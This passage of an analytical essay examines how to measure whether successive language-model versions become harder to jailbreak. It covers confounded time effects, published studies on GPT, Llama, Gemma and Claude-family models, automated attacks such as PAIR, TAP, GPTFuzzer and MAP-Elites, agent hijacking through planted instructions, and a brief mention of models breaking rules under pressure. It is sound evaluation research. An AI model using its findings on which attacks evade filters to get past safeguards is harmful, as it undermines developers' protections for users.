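Biologists use a similar design to study hosts and parasites. In a time-shift experiment, they test one population against opponents from its past, present and future, often by thawing frozen microbes (Gaba and Ebert, 2009, *Time-shift experiments as a tool to study antagonistic coevolution*). *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that testing only contemporaries can hide evolution because each side's adaptations offset the other's. A flat diagonal can hide change in the same way. *Host–parasite coevolution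 and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues) compares two results. In one experiment, viruses from later in the experiment infected a given population of bacteria better than viruses from its own time, which fits an arms race in which both sides keep improving. In the other, parasites of water fleas, preserved in pond sediment over about 30 years, infected hosts from their own time better than earlier or later ones. That fits a cycle in which defences come and go without either side becoming stronger overall. The invented table resembles the arms race, since the 2025 attacks work best on the oldest model. In a cycle, they would do worse on the 2023 model than on the 2025 one. The two processes can look alike over short periods, so comparing neighbouring model versions may not distinguish them.

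### Three effects but only two dates

Suppose that the success rate *y* depends on three things: the date of the attack, *a*, the date of the model, *m*, and the lag between them, *m* − *a*. If each has a linear effect, then

$$y = \mu + \alpha a + \beta m + \gamma(m-a)$$

where μ is a constant. (This α has nothing to do with the attack success probability, for which Chouldechova and colleagues use the same letter.) If attackers' methods improve over time, α is positive. If models become harder to attack, β is negative. If attacks lose force as they age, γ is negative. Collecting the terms gives

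$$y = \mu + (\alpha-\gamma)\,a + (\beta+\gamma)\,m$$

A tester can therefore estimate α − γ and β + γ, but not the three coefficients separately. The effects are confounded because adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from β leaves every predicted success rate unchanged.

Moving along a row of the table changes only the model date, so the slope is β + γ. Moving down a column changes only the attack date, so the slope is α − γ. Along the diagonal, the lag is always zero and the slope is α + β. None of these slopes is β alone, and β is what people usually want to know when they ask whether models are becoming harder to attack.

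The best linear fit to the invented table gives α − γ = 18.3 and β + γ = −17.5, in percentage points per year. The following explanations all fit the table equally well.

| Explanation | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks improve, models get harder to attack, and age doesn't matter | +18.3 | −17.5 | 0 |
| Models don't change, but attacks lose force with age | +0.8 | 0 | −17.5 |
| Models get easier to attack, but attacks lose force even faster | −6.7 | +7.5 | −25 |

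Social scientists call this the age–period–cohort problem. They want to separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year, but age is always the calendar year minus the birth year. Here the attack date corresponds to the birth year, the model date to the calendar year and the lag to age. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example about American voters. Suppose people become one point more likely to be Republicans with each year of age, and each birth cohort is one point more Republican than the cohort born a year earlier. A trend towards the Democrats over calendar time could cancel both effects exactly, and surveys would find no change.

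A larger study wouldn't solve this problem. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, it remains even if researchers observe the whole population or follow several cohorts over time. For attacks, testing more models and prompts would only give better estimates of the same two sums.

Leaving out one of the three variables only hides the problem. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that many studies do this without discussing it. A tester who relates success rates only to the attack date and the model date assumes that γ is zero, and will attribute to the models any loss of effectiveness that comes from the attacks' age.

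### Why attacks lose force with age

Attacks often stop working because the developer has learned about them, whether from a paper, a forum post, or its own logs once users start copying the attack. Researchers may also tell the developer before they publish. The developer may then have blocked the attack by the time the paper appears, so a tester who dates the attack by its publication will misjudge how long the developer took to block it.

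A provider can respond to an attack by adding a filter that recognises it. This changes the deployed system but not the model's weights, and the provider can add the same filter to old and new versions on the same day. The relevant lag is then the time from the attack to the test, rather than from the attack to the model's release. The success of random typos against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 suggests that such filters may also be narrow.

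The developer can also train the model to refuse published attacks. This changes the weights, so it applies even to downloaded copies that run without a filter. How much this improves the model depends on what it learns. If it learns to refuse particular wordings, the 2023 prompts will fail but rewritten ones may still work, and the first row of the table will fall much faster than the last. If it learns to recognise a harmful request in any disguise, it will also resist attacks that nobody has written yet. The first kind of learning contributes to γ and the second to β, but a test with only the published prompts would give the same result for both.

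Prompts can also get into training data by accident, since developers train on web text that includes papers and forum posts. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the success rate, because a forum post might show a model complying with a jailbreak, while a paper might describe the same prompt as an attack.

Retraining can also weaken an attack known only to its author, and a tester can't tell from a falling success rate alone whether the developer fixed it deliberately.

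### Changes in capability and effort

More capable models can be easier to attack in some ways. For example, an attack that hides a request in a cipher works only if the model can decode the cipher. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined how three of Anthropic's models answered difficult science questions under jailbreaks. Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (*r* = 0.79). The study measured how much of its ability a model keeps under a jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed. Still, its results suggest that a new version might be vulnerable to an attack that its predecessor could not follow, even if both are equally inclined to refuse. Mitra lists rising capability among the untested explanations for the high success rate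 against Gemma 3.

Capability also affects the lower left of the table, where new attacks are tested on old models. If a 2025 cipher attack fails on a 2023 model, it may be because the model can't read the cipher. Sending the model a harmless question in the same cipher would show whether it can.

Measured success rates also depend on the attackers' effort. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed prompt transformations almost never worked on either model. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses were the most successful on both. A retrospective test with fixed prompts could therefore give a success rate near zero for a model that a more persistent attacker can still break.

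The amount of effort put into an attack can also change the size of the gap between versions. In the same study, a single persuasive message, with no feedback or search, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, which makes the newer model look about 18 times as vulnerable. Across the two families of attack used on both models, the rates were 2.72% and 8.19%, a ratio of only about three. Fable 5.1 was easier to attack in both comparisons, but most of its apparent disadvantage under the single-message attack came from that attack's low success rate on Fable 5.

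The effort attackers put in usually changes over time, too. Suppose that the 60% on the diagonal took 10 queries per goal in 2023 and 1,000 in 2025. Models would have become harder to attack, because the same success rate would take a hundred times as many queries. A table that doesn't record the number of queries wouldn't show this.

### Assumptions and data that separate the effects

The two dates can't separate the three effects, so a tester needs other information, though it doesn't have to be precise. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, show how assumptions about the sign or size of one effect limit the others. For the invented table, suppose that attackers' methods aren't getting worse (α ≥ 0) and that attacks don't gain force with age (γ ≤ 0). Because α − γ is 18.3, γ must lie between −18.3 and 0, so β lies between −17.5 and +0.8. These assumptions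 rule out a large increase in the models' vulnerability, but they are compatible with no improvement.

Better information about γ narrows the range. If other tests had shown that attacks lose between 10 and 15 points of success for each year of age, β would lie between −7.5 and −2.5, and the tester could conclude that models were becoming harder to attack. That conclusion would depend on an accurate estimate of γ, since a five-point error in γ moves β by five points.

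The shape of the lag's effect can also help separate the three effects. The confounding affects only their linear parts, a result that *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) traces back to at least 1983. Researchers can still estimate bends and jumps from the data. They have a reason to expect a bend in the lag's effect, because a developer can't train a model on attacks that don't exist yet. They could therefore assume that the lag has no effect when the attack is as new as the model or newer.

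In the six cells of the invented table that meet that condition, the success rate rises by exactly five points for each year the attacks are newer and falls by exactly five for each year the model is newer. If this pattern also held for older attacks, the 2023 attacks would succeed 50% of the time on the 2025 model, but the rate in the table is 5%. So of the 55-point drop across the first row, 10 points come from models that are harder to attack and 45 from the age of the attacks.

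With real data this assumption could easily fail. If researchers tuned the 2025 attacks on the 2025 model, their success rate on it would be too high compared with their rates on the older models, and the last row would understate the improvement. If the older models were too weak to follow the new attacks, the rates on those models would be too low, and the row would again understate the improvement. Testers can check for the second problem with harmless requests, but to check for the first, they need to know which model each attack's author worked on.

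Researchers can also measure the causes directly instead of using dates as a substitute. *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can work if they measure and correctly model every step between one of the three variables and the outcome. For the lag, the steps would include whether the developer knew about the attack, whether a filter stopped it and whether the model had trained on it. Outside researchers rarely have all of this information about a commercial model, though its developer would have much of it.

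Unlike demographers, who cannot assign people a different birth year, testers can choose whether to publish an attack. Suppose a team develops two similar sets of prompts on the same 2023 model, publishes one and keeps the other private. If the published set does much worse than the private set on a 2025 model, publication is the likely cause. If both sets do equally badly, either the model has really improved or the prompts fit the new version poorly, and searching for new prompts on the 2025 model with the original budget would help to show which. Prompts sent to a hosted model pass through the provider's servers, so the team can be certain that the private set stays secret only if it runs the model on its own computers.

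## The same attacks run on successive versions

Two research teams ran jailbreaks on several of the same GPT-3.5 snapshots, one using prompts that people had shared online and the other using automated attacks. The snapshots date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations behind OpenAI's current models, but the comparison is still instructive because the two kinds of attack produced very different results for the same version change.

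### Shared jailbreaks on three GPT-3.5 snapshots

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks they had collected by similarity of wording and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two random ones. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions and asked each question five times. Because they did not select prompts for success, the sample included weak ones, and 18 of the 55 had success rates of 80% or less on the March 2023 version. The fall in the success rate from 68.5% in March to 10.3% in November is therefore less vulnerable to the selection effect than a result from a test that keeps only successful prompts. Some selection probably remains, since people are more likely to share a jailbreak that worked for them.

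Some of the prompts were also newer than the models. In five of the 11 groups, the latest prompt appeared online after 6 November 2023, the date of the last snapshot. Shen and colleagues did not report results by prompt age, so it is unknown whether the newer prompts worked better.

They also tested a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Average, 11 largest groups | Best prompt, 11 largest groups | Average, smaller groups | Best prompt, smaller groups |
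|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Three prompts from the smaller groups still had success rates above 80% on the November version. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the November version was only a little safer than its predecessors against someone willing to try a hundred or more. The average success rate mostly reflects how often someone who copies a jailbreak at random would succeed.

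Shen and colleagues used ChatGLM, a small open model, to judge whether each response answered the question. It agreed with human labels on 89.8% of 400 responses, but its reported precision and recall imply that it counted about 14% of failed attacks as successes. At that error rate, a model that never complied would have had an ASR of about 14%, which is higher than the 10.3% measured on the November version. The judge must therefore have had a lower false positive rate on that version, perhaps because short refusals are easy to recognise. Correcting for these errors would hardly change the March figure, so the fall is not in doubt. But nobody can tell from the published numbers whether the true rate in November was close to 10% or close to zero.

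### Did the November version recognise the prompts?

The November version answered plain questions as often as before, but it refused harmless sums when they were placed inside a jailbreak prompt. This suggests that something in the system had been trained to recognise jailbreak prompts by their form.

The results for the smaller groups fit this explanation. Their prompts started out slightly weaker, but in November they still had about a quarter of their original success rate, compared with about 15% for prompts from the largest groups. A developer who collects jailbreaks will see the popular ones most often, so a safeguard built from that collection should work best against those.

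Rewording the prompts also raised their success rate. When Shen and colleagues translated them into Chinese and back, the average rose from 10.3% to 34.4%. When they asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase the prompts, it rose to 36% or 38%, depending on the instruction. Both methods kept the idea behind each jailbreak. However, it took seven to ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's original success rate, so part of the gain may come from having several tries. Success rates also remained well below the 68.5% measured in March, either because the safeguard recognised some of the reworded prompts too or because the model had improved in other ways.

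It is harder to tell whether the safeguard was part of the model or a separate filter, because either would refuse a harmless arithmetic problem placed inside a jailbreak prompt and might miss a reworded version of the prompt.

### Automated attacks on ten GPT snapshots

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, compared ten GPT snapshots, along with successive models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. They added newer models as these came out, and the version that Liu and colleagues (2026) published in a journal reaches the same conclusions. They used three automated attacks:

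- GPTFuzzer starts from jailbreaks written by people and changes them at random, keeping the changes that work.
- PAIR has one language model write a jailbreak, read the target's response and try to improve the prompt, while another model scores the results.
- TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once and dropping the unpromising ones before they reach the target.

Liu and colleagues report three scores. The clean test score, or CTS, is the share of plain harmful questions that the model rejects. The robust test score, or RTS, is the share that it rejects when the question comes with an attack. Higher is better for both. The third is the performance drop rate:

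$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{CTS}-\text{RTS}}{\text{CTS}}$$

This is the proportion of the model's original resistance that the attack removes, so lower is better. The table below shows the first two scores for the GPT snapshots.

| Snapshot | Plain questions rejected (CTS) | GPTFuzzer rejected | PAIR rejected | TAP rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
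| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

GPT-4o was the only line in which the newest snapshot was the most resistant. By January 2024, GPT-3.5 had lost most of the resistance it gained in November 2023. GPT-4's January 2024 snapshot did best against all three attacks, and its April successor rejected GPTFuzzer's prompts about a quarter as often. A tester who compared only two GPT-3.5 snapshots could have found an improvement (between the first two) or a decline (between the last two).

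The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o looks even worse. PAIR failed half the time against GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, but less than a quarter of the time against GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot. Even so, each new GPT-4o snapshot resisted every attack better than the previous one. Whether OpenAI's models became harder to attack over this period therefore depends on whether one follows a single product line or the company's newest model.

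Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. The questions come from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, which has 160. If Liu and colleagues used all 160, two rates would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The change from 54% to 14% against GPTFuzzer is much larger than that, but the change from 22% to 23% in GPT-4o's resistance to PAIR could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues ran each test three times and report small variations between runs, but rerunning the same questions doesn't show how the results would differ with other questions.

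### Two accounts of the November snapshot

The shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested had a success rate about 57 percentage points lower on GPT-3.5's November snapshot than on its June one. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPTFuzzer's success rate fell by about 42 points, but PAIR's fell by 11 and TAP's by 10. Both teams found the November snapshot harder to attack, but the drop for the shared jailbreaks was about five times the drop for PAIR or TAP.

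GPTFuzzer's prompts are derived from jailbreaks written by people and often resemble them. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write their prompts, which need not resemble jailbreaks shared on forums. We would expect this order if the November snapshot, or a classifier attached to it, reacted to the typical form of a shared jailbreak. The rejection rate for GPTFuzzer also varied the most between snapshots in both the GPT-4 and GPT-4o lines. In GPT-4, it ranged over 40 points, compared with 18 for PAIR and 16 for TAP.

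PAIR and TAP may also have varied less because they adapted to each snapshot and could work around whatever had changed, while GPTFuzzer's prompts were fixed. The paper is unclear on this point. Liu and colleagues describe generating attacks with other models and then testing them on each version, which suggests fixed prompts. But they also describe the attacks as using the target's responses to refine the prompts, which is how PAIR and TAP normally work and would make them fresh attacks on each version. Readers therefore can't tell whether a difference between two snapshots in the table reflects a change in the model's resistance or how well old prompts transferred.

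The two teams also got different results for plain questions. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of theirs on every version, while Liu and colleagues found that the share rejected rose from 71% in June to 100% in November. The choice of questions may explain this. Shen and colleagues included requests for legal, financial and political help, most of which GPT-3.5 answered from the start, and these raise the average share answered on every version. The teams also used different judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 with a scoring prompt from Chu and colleagues, and *JailMeter* found that Chu and colleagues' method counts almost any cooperative reply as a success. Liu and colleagues' rejection rates may therefore be too low for versions that often cooperate but provide little of what was asked.

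### What the drop rate hides

The performance drop rate (PDR) can make a weak version look strong. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot rejected 53.7% of plain questions and 50.0% of PAIR's attacks, so its PDR is (0.537 − 0.500) / 0.537, or about 7%. The November 2023 snapshot rejected 91.2% of plain questions and 55.0% of the attacks, for a PDR of about 40%. By this measure the November snapshot was almost six times as fragile, although it rejected more plain questions and more attacks. The June snapshot's PDR is low because its rejection rate was already low without an attack.

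The score can even be negative. TAP's PDR on the June snapshot was −16%, because the snapshot rejected 62.5% of TAP's prompts but only 53.7% of the plain questions. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and attribute the low drop rates of GPT-4's June 2023 and April 2024 snapshots to those snapshots' low starting points. A tester comparing versions should look at the two rejection rates separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Among the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the newest rejected the most plain questions but did worse than its predecessors against attacks.

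Liu and colleagues conclude that upgrades did not make the models more robust, but their definition of robustness also covers two tests unrelated to harmful requests. One measures whether small changes to a text make the model misclassify it, and the other whether the model can tell a true answer from an invented one. GPT-3.5's November snapshot did badly on the first. On a standard set of film reviews, without any attack, it classified 19% correctly, against 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one. It often ignored the required answer format. These results matter to someone choosing a model, but for jailbreaks alone the record is mixed, and GPT-4o improved steadily.

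Successor models also show mixed results on tests that involve no attacker. ODCV-Bench measures whether models break rules when a task puts them under pressure. Violation rates fell in five of nine successor models and rose in the other four. These rates reflect the models' conduct, not their resistance to jailbreaks.

### One change at a time

Commercial versions differ in many ways at once, and outsiders can't undo the changes one by one. Liu and colleagues therefore made their own version of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by training it further on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour and changing nothing else.

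| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions rejected | 31% | 81% |
| GPTFuzzer rejected | 14% | 44% |
| PAIR rejected | 17% | 86% |
| TAP rejected | 16% | 91% |
| Film reviews classified correctly | 84% | 52% |

Safety training is known to have made this model much harder to attack and worse at an unrelated task. GPT-3.5's November snapshot showed the same two changes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety measures caused them.

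The gains against each attack don't match well, however. Training the Qwen model on general examples of safe behaviour raised its resistance to PAIR by 69 points and to TAP by 75, but to GPTFuzzer by only 30. The November snapshot instead gained most against GPTFuzzer. One small model is weak evidence about a large commercial one, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that OpenAI's change was aimed at familiar jailbreaks rather than at harmful requests in general.

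Liu and colleagues also tested two aliases weekly from late January 2024, using only the classification test because they didn't have time to run every attack each week. On 16 February, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, and accuracy on three of the five datasets dropped that week. The alias gpt-4 stayed on one snapshot throughout, and its scores barely changed, which helps to rule out a fault in the test as the reason for the GPT-3.5 drop. A retrospective attack test could also include an unchanged model as a control.

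### Inability mistaken for safety

A model can fail to give a harmful answer because it declines or because it lacks the ability. A simple attack success rate counts both as resistance, and Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 are probably an example of this.

Meta released Llama 2 in two forms. The base model was trained only to continue text, while the chat model was also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so one would expect it to reject more attacks. The table shows the rejection rates for both.

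| Llama 2 model | GPTFuzzer rejected | PAIR rejected | TAP rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| Base, 13 billion | 75% | 61% | 69% |
| Base, 70 billion | 58% | 36% | 51% |
| Chat, 7 billion | 76% | 43% | 56% |
| Chat, 13 billion | 68% | 54% | 68% |
| Chat, 70 billion | 65% | 43% | 57% |

The smallest base model has the highest scores in the table, though it had no safety training and is unlikely to have been refusing. A base model given a long, complicated instruction may continue the text in an unrelated direction, and the judge then finds nothing harmful in the result. The base models' scores fall steadily as the models get larger, which fits a growing ability to do what the prompt asks. The chat models, which can all follow instructions, show no such trend.

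Liu and colleagues explain the fall differently, concluding that larger models may be less secure because they offer attackers more to exploit. That could be partly true, since a model that can't follow an attack is in a sense safe from it. But if so, security should also decline with size in the chat models, and the 13-billion-parameter chat model did better than the smallest one against two of the three attacks.

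The mix of base and chat models also affects the comparison between generations. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3 did much worse than earlier generations overall. The chat models alone, however, show a modest and uneven improvement. Llama 3 rejected more attacks than Llama 2 in four of six comparisons (three attacks at each of two model sizes). The clearest gain was against PAIR in the smaller size, where the rejection rate rose from 43% to 59%. In the larger size, the rejection rate for TAP fell from 57% to 47%. The paper's text also wrongly says that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had the highest rejection rates in its group, while the table of scores gives it the lowest.

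Some attacks require much more ability from a model than others. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, set out to test whether newer versions are more secure, using ten models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Two of their four attacks disguise the request: CipherChat writes it in cipher, and ReNeLLM hides it inside another task, such as completing a story. When the same attacks are run on a small model from 2023 and a large one from 2024, part of any difference in ASR comes from how well each model can read the disguised request.

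The most useful comparison in this design is between three versions of Mistral 7B, because they have the same number of parameters and the same sampling settings. This limits how much differences in capability can affect the results, although a later version can still be better at following instructions. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are also close in size but come from different generations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo differ in almost everything.

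Wei and colleagues chose their judge more carefully than most. They paid a data-labelling company to classify 2,000 responses and compared eight automated judges with these labels. GPT-4o mini, the one they used, identified 86% of the successful attacks and, judging from their reported figures, wrongly flagged about 2% of the failed ones. OpenAI's moderation service identified only 23% of the successes. A study that relied on it would have missed most successful attacks and made every model look much safer than it was. But even with an accurate judge, the ASR is a poor guide to a model's willingness to help, because an attack also fails when the model misunderstands the request, and the judge correctly scores that response 0.

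### Harmless twins

A tester can measure ability directly by giving the model a harmless task that is just as hard as the harmful one. V3AST-Bench, a benchmark from October 2026, uses such pairs of tasks to separate safety from inability. If a model completes the harmless task but not the harmful one, lack of skill is an unlikely reason. If it fails at both, the tester learns little about its safety from the harmful task.

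The invented numbers below show how twins can change the reading of a comparison.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless twins completed | 40% | 90% |
| Harmful tasks completed | 20% | 30% |
| Harmful tasks completed, as a share of twins completed | 50% | 33% |

The ASR has risen from 20% to 30%, so an attacker gets more out of the new version. But the new version carries out a smaller share of the harmful tasks it is capable of, 33% instead of 50%, which suggests that its safety training works better. The last row is therefore more useful to a developer checking whether that training has improved, and the second row to someone assessing what an attacker can achieve.

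The calculation assumes that a harmful task and its harmless twin are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. A harmless chemistry question may rely on facts that are common in textbooks, while the harmful one relies on facts that the developer removed from the training data. The model would then complete the harmless task and fail the harmful one without refusing either.

A model may also refuse the twin. Shen and colleagues' harmless sum was a simple twin. GPT-3.5's November snapshot could certainly add 1 and 1, but a tester who recorded only whether its answers were right would have mistaken its refusals for an inability to do arithmetic. The tester has to record refusals separately from failed attempts, for the twins as well as for the harmful tasks.

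Twins, which are harmless tasks in the same format as the attacks, would help to interpret *JailMeter*. It found lower attack success rates (ASR) on newer Llama and GPT models, but also noted that small models can score low because they can't follow complicated attacks. Newer models tend to be more capable, so inability should mostly lower the rates on older ones, and the true gain in resistance to those 11 methods may be larger than the measured one. The exception is a newer model that is also smaller, such as a cheap version of an earlier model. Its low ASR may reflect its size, and only a test with twins would show how much. Even where inability plays no part, the age of the attacks could still explain the decline.

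### Equal success rates on unequal models

By Shen and colleagues' measure, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were equally vulnerable in March 2023. The researchers' 55 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 68.5% on both models. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions and GPT-4 answered 44%. But GPT-4 was much more capable, and the judge checked only whether a response answered the question, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

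For an attacker who wants working instructions, a success is worth little if the instructions are wrong. The chance of getting something useful is roughly

$$\text{chance of a useful answer} = \text{ASR} \times u$$

where *u* is the share of successful responses that would actually help. Suppose both versions have an ASR of 40%, but *u* is 10% for the old version and 50% for the new one. The attacker's chance of a useful answer rises from 4% to 20%. To bring it back to 4%, the developer would have to cut the new version's ASR to 8%. A fall from 40% to 20% would look like a large improvement in a trend of success rates, while the attacker's chance of getting real help would have more than doubled.

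This argument depends on a jailbroken model keeping most of its ability. If the attack made a strong model answer like a weak one, *u* would hardly change between versions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* gives evidence that the most capable models lose little ability. Equal success rates therefore probably understate the danger from a newer model when the harm depends on difficult knowledge or long chains of correct steps.

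For other harms, capability adds less. A weak model can already write an insult or crude propaganda, so *u* may be close to 100% for both versions, which would make the ASR a fair measure of the change in risk. Shen and colleagues' questions range from hate speech to malware, so a single average combines harms that may have different values of *u*. Splitting the results by type of harm would let a reader apply a separate value to each, though an expert would first have to estimate those values by checking whether the successful answers were correct.

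## Attacks made afresh for each version and exchanged between versions

A fixed attack reuses old prompts to test whether they still work on a new model version. A fresh attack measures how often an attacker with a given method and budget would succeed against that version. A developer can lower a fixed attack's success rate by blocking known prompts, but a fresh attack's rate falls only if working prompts have become harder to find.

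*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) found that hand-written jailbreaks got answers to 77.2% of forbidden questions from GPT-3.5's March 2023 snapshot, 66.1% from the June snapshot and 51.3% from the November snapshot. Prompts that an automated method wrote anew for each snapshot got answers to more than 80% from all three. The rates for hand-written jailbreaks are higher than the averages that Shen and colleagues measured, mainly because Takemoto tried 24 hand-written prompts on each question and counted the question as answered if any of them worked.

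*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares old and new attacks on a single model version. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The agent in the study ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. This version resisted previously tested attacks much better than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

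CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded version, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated office, and measured success on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. CAISI concluded that evaluations have to adapt to each new system.

A tester who stopped at 11% would have missed most of the upgraded version's vulnerability. But the 81% doesn't show whether the upgrade made a difference, because CAISI gives no figure for the same team's attacks on the earlier version.

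### Keeping the attacker constant

Fresh searches are comparable only if the attacker is equally good each time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study discussed earlier, reports that attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. An open-weight language model wrote the attacks, and Franco switched to a newer one before testing Fable 5.1. If the newer model was a better attacker, it would have raised the success rate on Fable 5.1 even if the two targets were equally resistant.

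Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole difference. A stronger attacker shouldn't make a target safer, yet the success rate of TAP, the tree search, fell by almost half on child-safety requests. Franco also expects a stronger attacker to help every kind of attack about equally, but success rose 18-fold for single persuasive messages and less than twofold for TAP. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because better writing may matter more for a single message, which has to work the first time, than for TAP, which gets feedback and can recover from a badly written prompt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

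Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44% of the attempts in this comparison, against 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, which is much closer than the overall rates of 5.0% and 8.8%. The overall rates are the better guide to an attacker's chances, since an empty reply is useless to the attacker, but the adjusted rates suggest that Fable 5 resisted TAP better largely because it returned nothing more often. For single persuasive messages, the adjustment made little difference, and the rates were still 0.7% and 9.5%.

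The budget probably mattered less here, because more than half of TAP's successes on each Fable model came at the first of three steps. A longer search with the same method would probably have found few more.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra used the same attacker on four open-weight models from Google's Gemma family. The results below come from the second version of the paper, from November 2026, which corrects serious errors in the first.

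The search method, MAP-Elites, looks for many different kinds of attack rather than a single very good one. It keeps its attacks in an archive laid out as a grid. Each cell stands for one combination of a strategy (such as role-play or posing as an authority), a text encoding (such as Base64, or none) and a category of harm. A run has five steps:

1. The search starts from 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.
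2. It creates 50 attacks by altering and combining earlier ones, and sends them to the target.
3. A judge, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, scores each response.
4. If an attack scores higher than the one in its cell, it takes that cell.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 for 200 rounds, which makes about 10,000 attacks.

A refusal scores 0, and a relevant but harmless response scores 0.3. A harmful response scores 1 if it addresses the request and 0.7 if it doesn't. Mitra counts any score of 0.7 or more as a success, so some successes may be harmful responses that don't address the request.

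The ASR in this study is the share of attacks in the archive that succeed, rather than the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. The archive keeps the best attack for every combination, even those that rarely work. A model can therefore have a low ASR and still be easy to break with one strategy. The measure is more useful for comparing models that faced the same grid than for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

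Mitra ran the search three times on each model, each time with a different random seed (a number that determines the random choices in a run). The table gives the average and standard deviation of the three runs. The rates for plain requests come from a single run per model.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
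| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ASR, fresh attacks | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |
| ASR, plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Non-refusal rate, fresh attacks | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. The three runs on Gemma 3 gave similar results, from 32.9% to 35.2%, but those on Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% with the same method and budget. If Mitra had run the search only once per model, the measured gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 could have been anywhere from about 2 to more than 25 percentage points.

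The averages also hide large differences between types of harm. For cybercrime, the ASR was 70% on Gemma 1, 47% on Gemma 2, 83% on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, it was 7%, 17%, 80% and 53%. Gemma 4 was the hardest to attack overall, but it was about seven times as vulnerable as Gemma 1 on misinformation. The figures for single categories are less reliable than the totals. On Gemma 4, for example, the copyright ASR was 3% in two runs and 69% in the third.

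### Reading a transfer matrix

Mitra then sent every archive, unchanged, to the other three generations. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each generation the search found attacks on and a column for each generation that received them. The diagonal holds the results of fresh attacks, and the other cells hold the results of fixed attacks.

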